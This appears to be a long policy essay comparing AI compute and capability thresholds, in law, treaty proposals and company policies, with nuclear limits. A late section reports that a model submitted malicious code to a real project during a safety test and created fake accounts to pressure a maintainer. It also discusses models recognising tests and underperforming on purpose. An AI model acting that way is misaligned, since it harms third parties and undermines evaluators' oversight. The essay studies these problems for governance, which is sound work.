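Training compute appeals to regulators for some of the same reasons as uranium and plutonium. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and a state needs large, unusual plants to make them usable in weapons. A company likewise needs thousands of specialised chips to do $10^{26}$ operations in a reasonable time, and few firms can make those chips.

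### Estimating a model's training compute

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward costs about 2 operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, another 4. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore recommend a simple formula for most cases:

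$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters in use for each token, and $D$ the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, but below the American order's $10^{26}$. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the texts gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$.

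DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is below both lines. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A regulator who counted all 671 billion parameters would estimate the model's training compute at about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, because the others aren't used in the computation for a given token.

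The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they reach. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Chips typically reach 20 to 60 percent of their top speed in training. At 40 percent, the run would have taken about 67 days, which is within the usual range of two to four months. The two methods seldom differ by more than a factor of two. The main legal thresholds for AI are a factor of ten apart, so an error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold, though it would be unacceptable in uranium accounting.

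Agreeing on which operations count is harder. A recital of the EU AI Act includes everything meant to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, the first and largest stage. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and apart from one small robotics model, they knew of no case above 14 percent. Outside developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each version would need a new calculation if fine-tuning counted.

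### The legal lines

These are the main lines and their status in early December 2026:

| Law or order | Line | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | The law presumes "systemic risk": the developer must evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
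| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Developers have transparency duties, with heavier ones for the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Illinois followed in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the state's law mirrors those of the other two states and covers models that bring in more than $500 million a year and require massive computing power. California's compute total includes later retraining of the same model, according to a legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

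None of these numbers came with a derivation. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy explained why it had chosen $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ rather than a larger or smaller number. American officials likely wanted to hear about models bigger than any that existed, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported one above $10^{26}$. The EU likely wanted to cover the best models already on the market, and Erben and colleagues think it probably set $10^{25}$ to match them. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were both estimated to be just above that threshold. California and New York kept the federal figure of $10^{26}$ after the executive order was revoked.

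Hafstad chose 20 percent enrichment in 1954 mostly because of what reactors needed, and the AI thresholds similarly reflect what the industry had built by 2023. But Hafstad also had advice from Los Alamos that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for a practical weapon, and nobody could have given lawmakers a comparable figure for AI.

### The EU line in practice

The EU made its compute threshold flexible in three ways. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable or influential as those above it. Article 51, as reprinted by ai-act-law.eu, also lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve.

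The Commission has added a lower threshold as guidance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes a draft of its guidelines that suggested $10^{22}$ operations as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and so subject to the Act's basic duties. The final version, in July 2025, used $10^{23}$. A model above this threshold can still be exempt if it can do only one narrow job. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model that only transcribes speech.

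The main threshold, $10^{25}$, has been harder to change. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended $10^{26}$ so that the threshold would cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought $10^{25}$ would overwhelm the regulator with older models that were probably harmless. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers'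 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper from October, still gives the threshold as $10^{25}$.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests exposed a gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. That summer, OpenAI models in internal testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu's commentator argues that it is unclear whether the duties apply to such models. If they do not, a company could train a model with many times the compute threshold and have no duties under these rules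 until it decides to sell the model.

### Caps in proposed treaties

The legal thresholds trigger paperwork and testing, but some treaty proposals would ban training above a compute limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI, built with anything like today's methods, to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.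 People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they set it low. They also looked at models close to the most advanced of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Both are above the proposed ban's threshold of $10^{24}$ and below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. The two models could therefore be used as evidence either that $10^{24}$ is close to the level at which models become dangerous or that a limit of $10^{25}$ is too high to cover dangerous models.

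### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected only through a series of loose correlations: compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction with ability, and ability with risk. They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold only as an initial filter, to identify which models to examine. Evaluations of what those models can do, sometimes tied to capability thresholds, should then determine which safeguards they need. EU law on online platforms similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to determine which platforms must assess their own risks.

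Hooker thinks compute is too crude even for this and calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters, and on a public leaderboard the best small model beat a growing number of large ones over time. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below any of the thresholds.

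Hooker's comparison of small and large models is a weaker objection than it looks, because it counts parameters while the legal thresholds count operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. The point about prediction is much stronger, and Heim and Koessler concede much of it. They reply that Hooker misdescribes the laws, which mostly use compute to decide who must report and run tests.

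That reply works for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers lose some time and money on evaluations, and in the EU they can ask for an exemption. The reply does little about dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter gives regulators no reason to examine the models it doesn't flag. The Commission can designate smaller models, but that helps only if someone has already noticed the danger.

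Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would cover the same small share of models whether the whole field was safe or dangerous. A nuclear equivalent would be to define highly enriched uranium as the most enriched 5 percent of each year's production.

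*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, uses pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, but accepts that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and give companies more certainty. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, similarly says lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it makes models of concern easy to identify in advance. This seems right. The best argument for a compute threshold in 2023 was that no other measure was available before training, and that is still mostly true.

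### How the line erodes

A fixed line gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same compute. The best-known measurement is by Ho and colleagues of the research group Epoch AI, who used data on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that needed $10^{25}$ operations at the end of 2023:

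| End of year | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 2025 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 2026 | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{22}$ |

The trend may have changed since 2023, and Erben and colleagues note that testing it on the largest models would be prohibitively expensive. If it has continued at the middle rate, a developer could now match a model from the EU's original target group with less than a twentieth of the compute, which would be below even the threshold for MIRI's ban.

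Developers can also benefit from compute that someone else has already used. In distillation, they train a small model on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest for schools. The same starting model reached 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. New York's legislature tried to address this problem in June 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that explicitly covered some distilled models.

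That kind of practice is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, though they usually take very little compute. They expected any shift away from pretraining to be gradual. Within a year, about 20 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 went to stages after pretraining. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, admit that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier. The EU's decision to count compute from all stages of training now looks wiser than the advice to count only pretraining.

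Training-compute totals exclude the compute used when people run a model. In September 2024 OpenAI published results for its model o1 on the same mathematics contest. The model scored 74 percent with one attempt per problem, 83 percent when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The training compute was the same each time. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing and emerging regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

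Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by counting more compute, for instance by adding a large model's training compute to that of any small model distilled from it. But a small model that a student distills in a weekend could then count as exceeding $10^{25}$ FLOP. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition also encourages developers to find designs that comply only technically.

### Why a critical mass does not erode

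The physical quantities behind nuclear limits do not change over time. The minimum critical mass of plutonium in water is about 530 grams, the same as when physicists first measured it. If it halved every 8 months, it would fall to about 23 grams in three years, and plants would have to replace their tanks.

The significant quantity might be a fairer comparison. The amount of plutonium a state needs for a weapon depends partly on skill, and Cochran and Paine criticized the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms because the necessary knowledge had spread since the 1950s. Nuclear limits based on what people can do with a material therefore also become outdated, but they do so slowly, and physics sets a minimum. Nobody has found a minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

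AI thresholds are also hard to set because the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year while the compute needed for any given ability has shrunk. A regulator would have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same abilities, or raise it to cover only the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed $10^{26}$. Erben and colleagues prefer to raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, mainly because regulators can examine only a limited number of models. That is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it assumes that an ability stops being dangerous once newer models have surpassed it. Heim and Koessler suggest this could happen if society learns to defend itself in the meantime. Regulators would need to check this for each ability, since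 better defences against hacking don't protect against biological weapons.

MIRI's proposal deals with erosion more directly than any of the laws. It would restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise a ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow more capable models each year. This is logical, but it shows how much harder a compute cap is to maintain than a limit on uranium or plutonium, since no nuclear treaty has to forbid research to keep a material's critical mass from falling.

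### Chips as enrichment plants

People often compare AI chips with fissile material, since both are scarce, countable and subject to export controls. Chips have more in common with centrifuges. A centrifuge does a certain amount of separative work a year, and a chip does a certain number of operations. In both cases the product is what matters in the end:

| Enrichment | AI | Where the comparison fails |
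|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Chips | Chips have many ordinary uses, and look the same in all of them |
| Separative work | Training compute | The work needed for a given enrichment is fixed, but the compute needed for a given ability falls |
| Enriched uranium | The trained parameters | Anyone who has the parameters can copy them |

The comparison also explains why released models are such a problem for compute limits. A state that starts with uranium at 20 percent enrichment needs little further enrichment work to reach weapons grade. A developer who downloads a trained model is in a similar position, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A limit on new training cannot remove models already stored on thousands of hard drives. By contrast, Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium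 is in one country, and diluting it would remove the problem.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined more than 50 years of nuclear inspections to see what they suggest for rules on AI. Baker focused on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because that seemed the easiest kind to verify. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to find affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing company secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early so that they could extend it quickly in a crisis.

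Later proposals are more detailed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a global register of chips, records of each change of owner, checks on their location, and limits built into the hardware. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police find existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building.

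The figure of 16 chips is fairly sound. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, the level at which training is banned, but only about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$, where monitoring is supposed to start. A hundred such groups working together could in principle reach $10^{24}$ in 18 days, but slow connections between them would delay the work, and many people would have to keep the secret. The IAEA relied on a similar argument about secrecy when it decided not to guard against small diversions from many plants at once.

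Inspectors could miss a large training run even on a declared cluster. Suppose they monitor 100,000 H100s, about the size of the cluster xAI installed in Memphis in 2024. At 40 percent of top speed, the cluster does about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations a year. If inspectors could account for those operations with a standard error of 1 percent, as the IAEA expected to do for plutonium, the error would be $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. By the formula used for nuclear material, the smallest hidden training run they could reliably detect would be about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is four times the EU's threshold and 40 times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

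Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the chips compute as well as how much. This is the greatest disadvantage of AI limits compared with nuclear ones. Inspectors can analyse a few particles to tell how far uranium has been enriched, as they did in Iran, but a chip used for a forbidden training run is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes even that distinction difficult, because much of the training consists of generating answers to problems, which is also what the model does for customers.

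## Whether AI capability thresholds can have a physical basis

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine. What a developer should do next usually depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are based on the danger itself, so they should be the AI limits most likely to have a basis like the physics of a chain reaction, if any can. For now, the companies that build the most advanced models write most capability thresholds.

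### How developers define a dangerous ability

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it last revised in July. A model meets the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

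Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

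Without the 2023 baseline, a model could stop counting as dangerous as soon as a rival released one just as good, because the team could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets a baseline for the same purpose. It compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. But "significantly" and "serious potential" are not defined numerically, and Anthropic now asks for a strong argument instead of specifying in advance which tests would show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

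Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 ties the biological threshold more directly to harm. A model reaches the threshold if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to what matters, but it requires an estimate of the expected harm.

On AI research, the companies' lines are further apart:

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
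|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (its higher level) | AI research is fully automated, shown for example by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, or could do the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost |

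A company progressing at three times its old pace would have passed Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's example of fivefold speed.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making in one year the progress that would have taken two at the old pace. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would mean a $9^2$, or 81-fold, improvement in a year.

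*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed for investors in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything observed in current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the judgement was about a single model, while the announcement was about where the research is heading.

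Under Anthropic's policy, the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to apply. Including expectation is sensible because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. Criticality engineers also act on expectation when they plan for floods that have never happened.

But those engineers can check their codes against experiments. Forecasts of AI acceleration have no such record, and some recent ones were very inaccurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the prominent forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

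The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the announcement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Its main measure was an Anthropic index that combines benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth over the preceding 19 months. The table draws on the accounts in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

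| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

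Researchers disagree about whether these figures meet Anthropic's threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its assessment, METR found it "plausible" that models existing on 15 July had crossed it, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment.

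### Whether the mechanism of harm is known

Physicists know how a chain reaction does harm, and the multiplication factor k describes the whole process in one number. Nobody has a comparable number for biological weapons. For a model's answer to lead to a catastrophe, a person has to want to cause one, obtain materials, succeed at difficult laboratory work and escape notice. A model affects only some of these steps. Experts understand the steps in outline, but they cannot combine them into a reliable probability of catastrophe.

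AI research is much more like fission, because it has a feedback loop. Better models speed up the research that produces better models. Suppose that each generation of models shortens the time needed to develop the next by the same factor $q$. If the first takes time $T$, the time for all the generations together is

$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q} \quad \text{for } q < 1$$

If the first generation takes six months and $q$ is 0.8, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 30 months. In practice, something would stop this, just as heat stops a burst of fission. Progress stays steady if $q$ is 1 and slows if $q$ is above 1, so $q = 1$ is a natural boundary, much like k = 1.

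Anthropic appears to be aiming for this boundary. It describes its threshold as an attempt to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI in a compounding loop. Since July the threshold has required that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. But the doubling itself is a round number unrelated to the boundary. Like a high neutron count, a doubled pace of progress shows that multiplication has occurred but not whether it is continuing, because the pace could double and then hold steady.

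To calculate $q$, someone would have to know how strongly each input affects progress, and Cotra's estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers shows how uncertain that is. In Anthropic's example, suppose that computing power keeps growing threefold a year. For the total to rise from ninefold to 81-fold, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times the pace because $27 = 3^3$. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ matter equally to the pace of discovery $P$:

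$$P \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

If $E$ doesn't change, tripling $P$ requires researchers to work nine times as fast, and doubling it requires them to work four times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The square root is an assumption, though. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, tripling the pace would need a speed-up of only about 5 times. If labour counted for one-third, the speed-up would have to be 27 times. The mechanism is fairly clear, but its constants are uncertain, whereas laboratories have measured the corresponding quantities in nuclear physics, called cross sections. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

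### Whether the threshold stays still

Critical masses do not drift, but Anthropic's thresholds have changed often since it published the first version of its policy in September 2023:

| Revision | Change to the thresholds |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research, and turns one for models that can replicate by themselves into a mere "checkpoint" |
| March 2025 | Splits the research threshold into automating entry-level work and causing dramatic acceleration |
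| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Clarifies what "doubling" refers to |
| May 2026 | Revises the upper threshold for biological weapons |
| July 2026 | Rules out a steady pace of research, even if it would be much slower without AI |

The April change was necessary because readers had interpreted the old wording in two ways. Anthropic explained that "doubling" could have meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different under Cotra's assumptions, where research labour must speed up four to nine times to double the rate of progress.

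In the year Anthropic met this threshold, it changed the wording twice. It gave reasons for the changes, and frequent revision is not always a fault, since the IAEA's significant quantities have probably stayed fixed for too long. But a company that can redefine its own threshold has more freedom than any fuel plant.

An AI threshold can also rest on a scale whose units vary in size. A kilogram of plutonium is the same amount whether it is the first or the eighth, but nobody knows whether ten points at the top of a benchmark index represent as much progress as ten points at the bottom. Anthropic counts going from a ninefold to an 81-fold improvement as a doubling because it measures progress on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, it would be a ninefold increase.

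A finished model can become more capable without any change to its parameters, as users find better prompts and connect it to better tools. Critical mass also depends on the material's surroundings, but engineers can list the conditions that matter and calculate the worst case. Developers have no such list of everything that people might later attach to a model.

### Whether others can repeat the measurement

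Bowen and Greene could recalculate 152 subcritical limits decades after committees had agreed on them. METR's assessment is the nearest equivalent for AI, and it shows how much such checks depend on access to evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could have helped other developers. Readers can therefore check the 1.9 figure, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR to believe it.

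The estimate also depends on which models an evaluator can see. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier calculation with fewer internal models gave about 1.7. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

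The formula for missing plutonium can be used to estimate how large a change in pace an evaluator could detect. If the error in METR's main estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 0.16. To keep false alarms and missed alarms to 5 percent each, the true pace has to differ from the comparison pace by 3.29 standard deviations, a factor of about 1.7. An evaluator could then reliably tell a doubling of the pace from a speed-up of less than about 1.2 times, but not from a larger one. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty about how to analyse the benchmarks.

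In August, Anthropic told the public that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted report that one of those indicators implied 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company had privately acknowledged that the acceleration could plausibly be above 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it was right, because no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

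Other ways of measuring the speed-up have their own problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

Surveys are cheaper, but METR (2026) warned when it published one in May that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. A controlled trial should be better because it compares the same kind of work with and without AI, but METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had declined to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who would have shown the largest speed-up were probably the most likely to decline.

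Some nuclear limits also fail this test. The decisive evidence on HALEU is classified, so outsiders debating it are in much the same position as readers of METR's redacted report.

### Whether anyone can calculate the distance to danger

An engineer can calculate that a column of uranium solution has a k of 0.93 and know roughly how far that is from an accident. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to do something similar by requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold. If models improve ninefold a year, as in the company's later example, that buffer lasts about ten months, or about five at double the pace.

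Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, writing that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. That explanation was honest, but nuclear regulators in a similar position kept their round margin of 0.05 because an imperfect margin is better than none. Google DeepMind has kept the general idea of a buffer, with tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

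One of the best measures of distance to a threshold has become less useful as models have improved. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide mainly because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks.

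Nobody can run the full test for biological weapons. The closest ethical substitute is a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model's help and some without. Such trials have to be large. If 5 percent of novices succeed alone, evaluators would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model doubles the success rate to 10 percent. The developer would probably release a better model before the evaluators had recruited and tested that many people.

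### Models that recognise a test

Unlike plutonium, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario with several models for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October.

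Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and stated more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may only be better at spotting a test, and the attack rate alone cannot show which.

The effect could be large. A hypothetical model might attack in 20 percent of runs when it treats the situation as real, and in 2 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, evaluators will measure an attack rate of 11 percent, and if a newer version recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate will fall to about 4 percent. The newer version will look much safer, even though both attack 20 percent of the time in real use.

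Tests could also overstate how readily a model would attack real targets, if it attacks only because it assumes that nothing in a test is real. The institute found some evidence against this explanation, since telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attack rate. A model's statement that it is being tested does not prove that recognising the test changed its behaviour, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

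The same weakness affects measurements of ability, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". People have falsified nuclear records too, as when an engineer at Mayak altered a log to bring a vessel within its limit. A second person with an instrument could have discovered that change, but an AI model may itself be the source of the false result, which makes this the hardest of the differences to overcome.

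### Agreement, risk thresholds and safety cases

Only some nuclear limits have the properties that AI thresholds lack. The 20 percent enrichment line and the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium are partly conventions, but both have been useful because governments accept them. AI companies could agree on an arbitrary number in the same way. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines AI research as fully automated when a company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed, and calls the 25 percent figure "pretty arbitrary".

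This is a good defence of arbitrary lines in general, but it does not yet apply to the companies' thresholds. A convention is useful because people share it, and Anthropic's twofold acceleration and OpenAI's fivefold example are different conventions that each company can change on its own.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a different foundation, risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern harm directly, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

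This approach resembles the NRC's, which combines probabilities with checkable features. It would at least make companies state the level of risk their thresholds represent. Without better estimates, though, that number would reflect the companies' intent more than a measurement of the risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the burden of making it falls on the developer. Anthropic's requirement for a "strong argument" works similarly, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases too. A safety case can include any available evidence and does not need a single decisive number.

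The value of a safety case depends partly on who can reject it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, given its size, wording and framing. Outsiders can therefore test a safety case, but Anthropic's chief executive and another company officer make the final decision. A nuclear fuel plant, by contrast, cannot get a licence unless it persuades the NRC.

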